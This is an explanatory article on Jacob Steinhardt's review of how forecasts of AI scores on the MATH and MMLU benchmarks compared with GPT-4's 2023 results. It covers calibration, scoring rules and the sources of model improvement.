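# Jacob Steinhardt's "AI Forecasting: Two Years In" (2023): how forecasts of AI benchmark scores held up against GPT-4

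## What was being forecast, and how did forecasters change their predictions after the first year?

"AI Forecasting: Two Years In" is a 2023 blog post by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. It compares several groups' forecasts of AI scores on two tests with the scores AI systems had reached by June 30, 2023. Metaculus, a public forecasting site that combines its users' predictions into one forecast, was the most accurate, and Steinhardt's own forecast was a close second. The forecasters he had hired through the platform Hypermind were the least accurate, mainly because they expected far too little progress on one of the tests.

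Those two tests are MATH and MMLU. Both are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI systems. Steinhardt, who asked for the predictions, is a co-author of both.

### The two benchmarks

MATH consists of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions, 5,000 of which make up the test. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) includes a problem that asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can pick from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is 7, because two yellows make one pair and the four colors give six mixed pairs. The problem takes no advanced knowledge, but a solver who forgets that the yellow marbles are interchangeable will get 15. The questions aren't multiple choice, so a blind guess is almost always wrong. A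 program checks only the final answer, so working earns no credit.

People find these problems hard too. Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students an hour to solve 20 of them without calculators. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right (40%), and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 (90%). Forecasters had only this small test as a rough measure of human performance.

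The best AI score in the paper was 6.9%, from a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 that was first trained on millions of simpler exercises. GPT-3, which is far larger but did not get this extra training, scored 5.2%. Extending the trend in their data, Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) to reach 40%. That is more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3's 175 billion. They concluded that large gains would require new algorithms. They also found that models scored worse when they wrote out their working before answering, a result that poorly predicted what happened the following year.

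MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. One of the easy questions is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26 and so on up to 100, with 75, 76, 22 and 23 as the options. The answer is 76, because both ends count. Many others require specialist knowledge. In one law question, a salesman ignores a hermit's no-trespassing sign, drives up the driveway and is hurt by an explosive charge the hermit buried there. The candidate has to decide whether the salesman can recover damages.

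With four options per question, guessing earns 25%. Online workers with no special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, based on the top 5% of human scores on the underlying exams where they had figures and educated guesses where they didn't. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and a smaller model tuned for answering questions scored 48.9%. GPT-3's results varied widely by subject, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry.

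A percentage point means something different on each test. Nearly all MMLU scores of interest fall between 25% and 90%, while MATH scores can start close to zero, so a ten-point surprise on MMLU is more significant than it sounds.

### The 2021 contest

In 2021 Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts on six questions, which he presented that August in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* on his blog, Bounded Regret. Two were geopolitical and concerned the computing power behind the largest AI experiments. The other four were about benchmarks: MATH, MMLU, the video recognition test Something Something v2, and a version of the image recognition test CIFAR-10 in which an adversary makes small changes to the pictures to fool the system. For each benchmark, forecasters predicted the highest score that anyone would have credibly reported for an eligible AI system by June 30 of 2022,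 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Between 60 and 70 Hypermind forecasters took part. Each of the six benchmark questions had a single $5,000 prize pool covering all four years. Payouts grew over time, and only $3,000 of the $30,000 total was for the 2022 round. Hypermind typically pays with a formula that lets forecasters earn the most, on average, by reporting the probabilities they believe.

In a competition like this, a forecaster spreads 100% of probability over all the possible scores instead of naming a single one, and gives more to the scores that seem more likely. The median is the score that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to land above or below. Similarly, if someone's 10th percentile for MATH is 55%, they think there is a one in ten chance that the score will be below 55%. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is a 90% interval, and the forecaster expects the result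 to fall inside it nine times out of ten.

Once the real score is known, one can find its percentile in the forecast distribution. A result at the 50th percentile is the forecaster's median, and a result at the 99th means the forecaster gave only a 1% chance to a score that high. Forecasters are well calibrated if, over many forecasts, outcomes happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, their 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes miss, so one miss proves little. Two benchmarks a year don't provide much evidence either, especially when the same few language models tend to push up the scores on both.

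The forecasts for MATH startled Steinhardt. The best score when forecasting began was 6.9%, and the median forecasts were 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. He had expected the problems to stay hard for years, and he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would even have included 50%. He decided that the forecasters were probably right and that he was wrong, and said he now expected faster progress over the next four years than he had before.

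### The first year's results

On June 30, 2022 the first set of questions came due.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Recognizing images despite tampering | 70.4% | 66.6% |

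The results in the top two rows fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, while the errors in the bottom two were ordinary. If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd's intervals would miss two or more results only about 5% of the time. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20% on MATH. Steinhardt's *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), an invited talk at a workshop on mathematical reasoning, discussed what people should and shouldn't conclude from the miss.

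Steinhardt also noted that the only benchmark where progress fell short of the forecast was the one most closely related to safety. He found it somewhat worrying that capabilities were improving faster than forecast while robustness, the ability to withstand tampering, was improving more slowly. However, a gap of 3.8 points on a single test is weak evidence of such a pattern.

The MATH result came from Minerva, a mathematics model that Google announced on June 30, 2022, the day the questions resolved. Steinhardt heard that the timing was pure coincidence. If Google had waited until July 1, the best score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

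Minerva's score was already far above the 31% that forecasters had expected for June 2024, and within two points of their median for June 2025, which was still three years away. They had underestimated how fast MATH scores would rise, regardless of whether the announcement came before or after midnight.

Steinhardt thought that people who build AI systems would have made worse predictions than the forecasters did. As evidence, he noted that he had called the MATH forecasts surprisingly aggressive in August 2021, and they turned out not to be aggressive enough. He also believed that he expected somewhat faster progress than the typical machine learning researcher, and some of his students said much faster. When his group first released MATH, at least one person told them that the dataset was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what models could do.

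None of this is strong evidence. One item is Steinhardt's impression of his colleagues, another is a single remark, and no researcher had written down numbers in advance that anyone could check. The closest thing to a written forecast is the MATH paper's estimate that a model would need 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%. Minerva passed that score with 540 billion, partly by using techniques that weren't in the paper's trend line, such as writing out its reasoning step by step and taking a majority vote over many attempts at the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues had said that new methods would be necessary, but they didn't say when those might arrive, and the paper gives little reason to expect them within 16 months.

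### The new forecasts of summer 2022

The contest still had three years to run, and everyone could now revise their forecasts. Metaculus posted its own versions of the questions, copying Hypermind's rules so that both crowds were predicting the same thing. Its MATH question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), opened on July 4, four days after Minerva was announced. The companion page, *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* ("SOTA" is short for state of the art), gives the failure of the first-year forecasts as the reason for asking again.

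Steinhardt also made his own forecasts. He had just argued publicly that machine learning researchers would have predicted less accurately than the forecasters, but he couldn't prove it because researchers mostly share their expectations in conversation and don't write them down. He suggested that researchers who wanted to show they could do better register predictions for the coming year, which he hoped would also improve their calibration. In a one-hour meeting, his research group listed considerations, looked up facts, made forecasts, argued about them and revised them. On July 17, 2022, he published the resulting forecasts for June 30, 2023, along with his reasons.

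| Percentile | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 55% | – |
| 18th | – | 74% |
| 25th | – | 77% |
| 33rd | 66% | – |
| 50th (median) | 73% | 82% |
| 75th | – | 89% |
| 80th | 84% | – |
| 90th | 90% | – |

Steinhardt's percentiles are unevenly spaced because he wrote down the points his reasoning produced. His 18th percentile for MMLU, for example, reflects an 18% chance that nobody would publish a record-setting language model all year. His distributions were wide. On MATH, he gave a 10% chance to a gain of less than five points over Minerva and a 10% chance to a score above the 90% that the Olympiad gold medalist got. On MMLU, he gave about a 25% chance to a score above 89%, roughly the level of human experts.

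Steinhardt's forecast wasn't wholly independent of the Metaculus crowd's. His first median for MATH was 71%, but he raised it to 73% after seeing that Metaculus was at 74%. On MMLU, the two forecasts were already so close that he left his unchanged. The two later scored about equally well partly because his forecast took Metaculus's into account. He also pointed out the awkward fact that the rules for MATH made him the judge of any ambiguous result.

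Hypermind's forecasters had also raised their predictions, but by less. In July 2022 their medians for the following June were 64.1% on MATH and 72.5% on MMLU. Most of the increase on MATH, from a median of 21% a year earlier, was forced, because Minerva had already scored 50.3% and a record can't fall. The further progress they expected over the next twelve months is a better measure of how much they had changed their minds. In 2021 their medians implied a gain of about 8 points on MATH between June 2022 and June 2023. In July 2022 they implied about 14, while Metaculus forecasters expected about 24 and Steinhardt 23.

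The two forecasts differed more, in relative terms, on MMLU. The record was 67.5%, and Hypermind's median forecast predicted a gain of 5 points, while Steinhardt predicted 14.5. He said at the time that Hypermind's figure seemed too low, because he estimated that just combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2%. Hypermind kept its forecasts open until August 14, so its forecasters had four weeks to read and respond to his comment.

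The first-round surprise changed forecasts for the later years even more. The Metaculus medians for MATH were 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025, up from the 31% and 52% that Hypermind's forecasters had predicted the previous summer. For MMLU, the Metaculus medians were 88% and 93%. Steinhardt singled out the 93% forecast because it meant that a single model would match specialists across most of the 57 subjects within three years.

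## How were the forecasts scored against the 2023 results, and who did best?

By June 30, 2023, the record was 86.4% on MMLU and 69.6% on MATH. Both scores came from GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had released in March.

### Where the two results came from

The MMLU score appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI put five sample questions with answers in the prompt before each test question and did not tune the model for the test. The best earlier scores in the report are 70.7% for a model given the same kind of prompt and 75.2% for Google's Flan-PaLM. GPT-4 came within four points of the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for human experts.

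The MATH score comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper that appeared in May, about a month before the deadline. The paper compared ways of training a reward model, which rates another model's solutions. The researchers trained GPT-4 further on about 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text and had it write 1,860 solutions to each test problem. They then tried three ways of choosing one answer per problem.

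| Method of choosing the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Take the most common answer | 69.6% |
| Take the solution rated highest by a model trained on whether final answers were right | 72.4% |
| Take the solution rated highest by a model trained on people's ratings of each step | 78.2% |

So the official record was the paper's baseline, the simple method the reward models were supposed to beat. The contest's rules, which Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022) quotes in full, excluded the 78.2%. On MATH, a system could write out its working and train on anything except the test set. On MMLU, developers couldn't train a system specifically on MMLU data. They didn't have to release the model, but they had to report the score in a paper or an official announcement. Doubtful cases would be settled by a public leaderboard for MMLU and by Steinhardt for MATH.

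Lightman and colleagues had trained on part of the test set. They collected 800,000 ratings of individual steps in solutions to 12,000 problems. MATH has only 7,500 training problems, so the other 4,500 came from its 5,000 test problems. They tested their models only on the remaining 500, so the reward model never trained on the problems it was tested on. That is a sensible way to run an experiment, but it breaks the contest's rule, so Steinhardt excluded the result. He put the gain this excluded at about ten points (the exact figure is 8.6). He doesn't discuss the 72.4% in his post.

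A score of 69.6% on 500 test problems is 348 right answers. If the 500 are a random sample, the score on all 5,000 problems could easily have been four points higher or lower, so differences of a point or two between MATH forecasts mean very little. This doesn't affect who was right under the rules, since the question was about the highest reported score.

### Calculators and code

After Steinhardt published his evaluation, a reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the MATH record had already risen to 84.3%. That score came from *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which tested a version of GPT-4 that can write and run programs while it works on a problem. The model scored 69.7% with an ordinary prompt, 73.5% when the prompt also told it to check its answer with code, and 84.3% when the researchers took a vote over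 16 attempts and gave more weight to answers that had passed the check.

The paper came out in August, too late to affect the 2023 result, but readers argued about whether scores like this should count in later years. One commenter, who had helped collect the human scores for MATH, said no, because the students had worked without calculators, as do contestants in the competitions that many of the problems come from. In one of those competitions, a short program can often find the answer by trying a thousand possibilities, so a problem solved this way tests little more than the ability to write a short program. The commenter didn't object to calculators on MMLU, because many of the underlying exams allow them. Another reader replied that the program runs on the same hardware as the model, and that a model could in principle contain its own calculator. The first commenter answered that a "no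 calculators" rule in an exam doesn't forbid mental arithmetic.

The no-calculator rule appears in an early 2022 comment under Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a separate Metaculus question. The rules for Steinhardt's contest don't mention tools. Steinhardt seems to have assumed that they were allowed, because his 2022 forecast listed calculators as a possible source of improvement. If the 84.3% result had arrived seven weeks earlier and he had accepted it, it would have been at about the 80th percentile of his forecast and above Metaculus's July 2022 75th percentile, which was 83%.

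### How Steinhardt scored the forecasts

Steinhardt judged how well each forecaster had done by where the results fell in their distributions, without calculating scores.

His own percentiles can be worked out roughly from the points he published. On MATH, he had put 66% at his 33rd percentile and 73% at his 50th. The result, 69.6%, is about halfway between. On MMLU, his 50th percentile was 82% and his 75th was 89%, and the result of 86.4% is a bit more than halfway. Drawing a straight line between the points gives:

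- MATH: 33 + 17 × (69.6 − 66) / (73 − 66) ≈ 42
- MMLU: 50 + 25 × (86.4 − 82) / (89 − 82) ≈ 66

Steinhardt reports the 41st and 66th percentiles, presumably because he used a smooth curve. He expected slightly too much progress on MATH and slightly too little on MMLU, but neither result should have surprised him much.

The weakness of this method is that a vague forecast can look good. Suppose a forecaster knew only the July 2022 records, 50.3% on MATH and 67.5% on MMLU, and spread probability evenly from each record up to 100%. The results would have fallen at the 39th and 58th percentiles of those forecasts. That looks about as good as Steinhardt's forecast, though it required no thought about AI.

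The usual remedy is a proper scoring rule, a formula that rewards honest probabilities, like the one behind Hypermind's payouts. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose someone believes there's a 70% chance that the MATH record will pass 65%:

- If they report 70%, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
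- If they report 100%, their expected score is 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30.

Forecasters who overstate or understate their confidence get a worse score in expectation. For forecasts of a quantity, the logarithmic score also penalizes both. It depends on how much probability the forecaster put near the true value, so it rewards precision as well as accuracy.

Under a logarithmic score, Steinhardt would have narrowly beaten the even spread. Near the MATH result he had about 2.4% of his probability on each percentage point, against 2.0% for the even spread. Near the MMLU result he had 3.6%, against 3.1%. The small margin doesn't show that he lacked skill, because he had allowed for a year in which progress stalled, and the even spread would have done badly in such a year. But two results are too few to tell whether a forecast was careful or just lucky.

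In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Prieto (2023) calculated logarithmic scores, a type of proper score, for a larger set of similar AI forecasts on Metaculus. They averaged 0.70 when the questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's resolved questions about quantities (higher is better). The crowd did better than chance on AI but much worse than usual, so its forecasts look weaker here than they do on MATH and MMLU.

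### Metaculus, Steinhardt and Hypermind

Only these three had forecast scores for June 2023, so only they could be checked against the results. Comparing medians with results is crude because it ignores how confident each forecaster was, but it measures them all on the same scale. The Metaculus median for MMLU comes from a reader's comment under *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, and the Hypermind medians are from July 2022, a few weeks before its forecasts closed.

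| Forecaster | MATH median | Error | MMLU median | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 74% | 4.4 too high | 83% | 3.4 too low |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 3.4 too high | 82% | 4.4 too low |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 5.5 too low | 72.5% | 13.9 too low |

Metaculus and Steinhardt had the same total error across the two benchmarks, but Steinhardt gave Metaculus a slight edge. He had underestimated MMLU by more than he had overestimated MATH, so a slightly higher forecast on both would have been better overall. His judgment is reasonable, given that a point on MMLU means more than a point on MATH, but the gap is far too small to show that either was the better forecaster.

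Hypermind's record was mixed. On MATH the result fell within its range, and Steinhardt thought it had done better than he or Metaculus had, because its distribution was narrower. Only here did he give credit for precision, as a proper scoring rule would have. On MMLU the result was far outside Hypermind's distribution. The same thing had happened on both benchmarks the year before, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. GPT-4 was also only part of the problem, since Flan-PaLM had already passed Hypermind's MMLU median by October 2022, two months after the forecasts closed.

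One Hypermind forecaster suggested some reasons in the comments. The other participants seemed less well informed, and the site displayed current scores, which could have pulled uninformed guesses downward. The commenter also recalled that an earlier version of the site had limited how wide a forecast's distribution could be. If so, some of Hypermind's overconfidence in the first year came from its software. The commenter had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score months before it was public.

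### The tournament forecasters

Steinhardt also wanted to compare AI experts with good general forecasters. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had brought together 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity and the rest superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong forecasting record across many subjects. The participants made forecasts, tried to persuade each other where they disagreed, and then forecast again. The organizers had asked about MATH and MMLU, but only for 2024 and 2030.

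The 2024 results weren't known yet, so Steinhardt used Metaculus's forecasts for June 2024 in their place. As of August 2, 2023, their medians were 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU. He used these forecasts to estimate the probability that the real score would be above each group's 95th percentile. For well-calibrated forecasters, that should happen 5% of the time.

| Whose 95th percentile | Chance of a higher MATH score, per Metaculus | Chance of a higher MMLU score, per Metaculus |
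|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| XPT AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | – |

The superforecasters had given a 5% chance to MMLU scores that Metaculus, a year later, gave a 50% chance.

The AI experts' forecasts looked better because they were centered on higher scores, even though their distributions were narrower. On MATH their median was 80%, almost the same as the 80.7% Steinhardt had forecast for 2024 at around the same time, but their 95th percentile was 95%, compared with his 97.5%. He attributed this difference to practice, since most new forecasters don't realize how wide a 95% interval has to be.

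Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly equal first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and Hypermind. The experts' ranking surprised him because a year earlier he had thought experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. He suggested that experts who choose to register forecasts may be better than average. He also thought people take more care over a written forecast with a small prize attached than over a remark in a hallway.

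### How much the ranking can bear

The ranking depends on two results, both from GPT-4. If OpenAI had released it four months later, both records would have been lower.

The MATH result also depended on a single paper, by Lightman and colleagues. In April 2023, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got 53.9% from GPT-4 by feeding its earlier answers back to it as hints. Zhou and colleagues still listed that as the previous best in August. Without the Lightman paper, the record would probably have been about that level, just below Steinhardt's 10th percentile and 20 points below Metaculus's median. Hypermind's forecast would then have been the closest of the three.

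Scoring the XPT against Metaculus creates a different problem, since Metaculus was also one of the forecasters being compared, and anyone who disagreed with it was bound to look worse. Steinhardt defended the choice on the grounds that Metaculus' forecast had a year of extra information and that Metaculus had done well in 2023. But that record consists of only two results, and Metaculus' later updates add little to it. On the MMLU question, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, its last 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 85.6%, 86.6% and 87.9%. These fit the result well, as one would expect, since OpenAI had already published it.

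Still, the order of the two XPT groups doesn't depend much on the measure used, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found that it stayed the same when the actual results came in. The case for ranking the superforecasters above Hypermind is weaker, because Steinhardt judged Hypermind on what happened in 2023 and the superforecasters on what Metaculus expected for 2024. Hypermind had also forecast 2024, so he could have compared them on the same question.

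The groups also forecast at different times. Steinhardt's and Metaculus's forecasts date from July 17, 2022, Hypermind's from no later than August 14, and the XPT's final ones mostly from around October. The later groups had more information, so timing doesn't excuse them. Timing matters more for the XPT's first round, around July, when the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, even though Minerva had just reached 50.3%. Steinhardt counted this against them but acknowledged that they might have run out of time and that the experts might have heard about Minerva sooner.

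Steinhardt was also judging a contest he had entered, which he had called "a bit sketchy" in advance. His one real decision was to exclude the 78.2% MATH score, which happened to help him. If he had counted that score, his MATH median would have been off by 5.2 points and Metaculus's by 4.2, so Metaculus would have beaten him on both benchmarks. The rule against using the test set is clear enough that another judge would very likely have excluded the score too.

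Steinhardt had moved his MATH forecast toward the Metaculus crowd's before publishing it, which made it less accurate. He would have beaten Metaculus if he had kept his first forecast. Its median, 71%, was only 1.4 points too high, and the result would have fallen at about the 47th percentile of its distribution.

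## Was Steinhardt's own forecast right for the right reasons?

A forecast can be accurate by luck. For example, Steinhardt wrote in his 2023 post that if he had expected MATH scores to rise because of better prompts, and they rose because models got bigger, he would have misunderstood what was happening even if his number was right. He could check for this because he had published his reasoning along with his forecast in July 2022. Most of that reasoning holds up, but parts of his check depend on guesses about GPT-4 that nobody outside OpenAI could confirm.

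### Why Minerva did so well

His research group began by asking why Minerva had beaten earlier systems by so much, since the same methods might work again. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) contains most of the answer. Google made Minerva by further training PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, with the formulas kept intact. The researchers also used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a few worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write out its steps before it answers. PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH, and Minerva scored 33.6%.

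Taking a majority vote over 64 attempts at each problem added the other 16.7 points. This works because wrong attempts can give many different answers, such as 6, 10 or 15 on the marble problem, while correct attempts all give 7. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which tested the method earlier, reports a similar gain of 17.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

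### The MATH forecast

The group then listed improvements that Google hadn't yet made. The biggest was a better way of choosing among Minerva's attempts at each problem. A smaller Minerva, with 62 billion parameters, scored 43.4% with voting. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that on more than 68% of the problems, at least one of its 256 attempts was correct, with sound reasoning. A perfect way of choosing would therefore add about 25 points, and Steinhardt could easily imagine a better method adding 8.

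Another possible improvement was to balance the size of the model against the amount of training text. The computing power needed to train a language model is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one for the other. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best balance. They modeled a system's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, as

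loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the error that no model could avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. If a developer spends almost everything on size, the last term stays large. Earlier advice was that with ten times the computing power, developers should make the model 5.5 times bigger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

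They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with about the same computing power. The resulting rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, GPT-3 should have been trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, but it was trained on 300 billion.

PaLM was also trained on too little text for its size. Steinhardt estimated that Chinchilla's balance of model size and training text was worth as much as making a PaLM-style model four times bigger. Minerva had gained 7 points when its size increased 8.7 times, so he estimated that better balance would add about 4 points, though he doubted that anyone would pay for it.

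The rest of the list was more speculative. Google had trained the largest Minerva on only 26 billion tokens from a collection of 38.5 billion, and Steinhardt guessed that more of this training would add 5 points. He thought better chain-of-thought prompting might add 3 to 5 points, or possibly 10, and a larger model a couple more. His middle estimates for the whole list add up to about 23 points, but he didn't expect every improvement to happen. If a large lab tried to raise the score, he thought there was a 25% chance of gaining less than 14 points, a 50% chance of gaining more than 21, and a 20% chance of gaining more than 28. Gains of 14, 21 and 28 points would bring the record to about 64%, 71% and 78%.

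He also extrapolated from past progress. The record on MATH had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, or 2.9 points a month by his calculation. Another year at that rate would bring it to 85.1%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early jump, so he guessed that scores on MATH would rise at 60% of their earlier pace, reaching 71% after a year.

The monthly rate is slightly wrong. A rise of 43.4 points over nearly 16 months is about 2.7 a month, and correcting the rate lowers the two forecasts to 83% and 70%. A bigger problem is that the trend has only two points, and the whole rise came on the day Google announced Minerva. Using 60% of the earlier pace was also a guess. At half that earlier pace the forecast would have been 68%, and at 70% of it, 75%. Both methods gave 71%, but this is weaker support than it looks, especially since the same people made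 both estimates in the same hour.

Steinhardt also estimated the chance of a year without significant progress, meaning a gain of 5 points at most. He counted six record-setting language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models appear at random at that average rate, the chance of a year with none is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He guessed that major papers on mathematics appeared about 1.1 times a year, which gives a 33% chance of a year with none. If the two were independent, the chance of a year with neither would be 6%. But their slow years probably tend to coincide, and a lab with a new model might not test it on MATH, so he settled on 12%.

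His estimate of 71% assumed that somebody would make progress. Strictly, he should have lowered his median to about 69% to allow for the 12% chance that nobody would. But he had underestimated progress before and thought he should adjust upward for that. He weighed all this by intuition, settled on 71%, and raised it to 73% after looking at Metaculus.

### The MMLU forecast

For MMLU, Steinhardt relied more on past trends, because many models had taken the test and scores had risen more steadily. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at the 19 science and mathematics subjects, where it scored 75.0% to Chinchilla's 54.9%. He calculated what a model with the strengths of both would score:

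- Gain from Minerva's subjects: (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points
- Combined score: 67.5 + 6.7 = 74.2%

Nobody had built a model that combined the advantages of Minerva and Chinchilla, and Steinhardt gave a 65% chance that someone would do so within the year. Minerva belonged to Google and Chinchilla to DeepMind, then a separate lab with the same parent company. More than half of the gain also depended on majority voting. Without it, Minerva scored 63.9% on these subjects, and the combined score would have been only 70.5%.

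Steinhardt made two estimates, both starting from 74.2%. In the first, further improvements, such as better reasoning in science subjects, might add 5 points and bring the record to 79.2%. The second used the recent trend. Scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, and a year at 75% of that pace would add 10.8 points, for a record of 85%. He leaned toward 83%, then lowered his forecast to 82% to allow for an 18% chance that no new language model would set a record.

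The trend estimate is generous because it starts from a score that no model had achieved. Adding the same 10.8 points to the actual record gives 78.3%. GPT-4's 86.4% was above both figures, so starting from the hypothetical score made his forecast more accurate. That doesn't show the method was better, since he would also have come closer by starting from the actual record and assuming no slowdown, which gives about 82%.

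### Where the MATH gain came from

After the 2023 results, Steinhardt estimated how much each source had contributed to the new MATH record. The table compares these estimates with his from the year before.

| Source of improvement | Points expected in 2022 | Points credited in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better balance of size and training text | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| Larger model | A couple, if it happened | 5 |
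| More general training text | Not considered | 2 |
| Better chain-of-thought reasoning | 3–5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| More training on mathematics | About 5 | −1 |
| Better choice among attempts | 8, possibly 25 | 0 |

The 2023 figures add up to 18 points, the rise Steinhardt reported, but the record rose by 19.3. He seems to have chosen figures to fit a total that was slightly off. Some of the difference could come from additional voting, which he left out. The GPT-4 result took a vote over 1,860 attempts per problem, compared with Minerva's 64. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that 64 attempts achieve about 97% of the score that voting can reach, so the extra attempts might have added a point or two.

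The first three rows are guesses, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, the computing power used to train it or how it put together the training data. OpenAI showed that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from much smaller training runs, so it clearly planned the training with care, but we don't know how it balanced model size against the amount of data. Developers also have reasons to depart from Chinchilla's rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that some developers deliberately train a smaller model on more text because it is cheaper to run.

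Steinhardt's figures in these three rows, for balance, size and general text, add up to 11 points, or 10 after his deduction for less mathematical training. Zhou and colleagues reported that plain GPT-4 scored 42.2% on MATH, 8.6 points more than Minerva without voting. The two models had different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that his total for general improvements was about right. How much each of the three contributed is unknown.

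The 8-point figure is the most doubtful. Before testing GPT-4, Lightman and colleagues had it solve MATH training problems, kept the solutions with correct final answers, and trained it on those solutions. Steinhardt called this chain-of-thought distillation, in which the model learns from worked solutions instead of seeing a few in its prompt. The researchers wrote that this training was meant only to teach the model to put each step on a new line and was "not intended to teach the generator new skills". Steinhardt suspected it had raised the score anyway.

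He based this on *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), in which Huang, Gu and colleagues trained PaLM on its own solutions. They had no answer key, so for each question they kept the solutions that led to the most common answer. The model's score on GSM8K, measured with majority voting both times, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. GSM8K is much easier than MATH, though, so the gain might not carry over.

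Some evidence points the other way. When Lewkowycz and colleagues trained the smallest Minerva on the solutions that come with MATH, its score fell from 14.1% to about 13%. The same training raised the smallest PaLM's score from 1.5% to 5.6%. The researchers concluded that such training helps less when a model has already learned from good mathematical text. But this Minerva model was small and trained on solutions written by people, so the result doesn't rule out a gain for GPT-4.

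Other GPT-4 scores don't show how much the distillation step contributed either. If voting helped GPT-4 as much as it helped Minerva, it would have raised the plain score of 42.2% to about 59%, leaving 11 points for the extra mathematical training and the distillation together. But Zheng and colleagues got 53.9% from GPT-4 with better prompts alone. Adding the same gain from voting to that score gives 70.6%, which leaves no points for the training or the distillation. The distillation could therefore have added eight points or none. Testing the same model with and without that step would show how much it added.

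Even the sign of the −1 is uncertain. Steinhardt compared the 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text in OpenAI's collection with the 26 billion that Minerva trained on. GPT-4 went through the collection twice, so the fairer comparison is 3 billion with 26 billion. Lightman and colleagues had also filtered the collection more strictly for problem solving. Steinhardt noted this and added that GPT-4 might have seen a lot of mathematics in its original training, but that too little was public to tell.

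According to OpenAI's technical report, the company mixed problems from the MATH and GSM8K training sets into GPT-4's original training text to improve its mathematical reasoning. These problems were a tiny fraction of the text, and OpenAI held some back, so GPT-4 may or may not have been trained on any particular one. The contest's rules allowed the use of these problems. GPT-4 had therefore been trained on this type of problem before Lightman and colleagues began their own training, which makes it harder to say that the model had less relevant preparation than Minerva.

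### How good was the reasoning?

Steinhardt called his reasoning about MATH "good but not great". He had identified most of the sources of improvement but forgot that larger models are usually trained on more text. He also assumed that a new model would keep all of Minerva's advantages.

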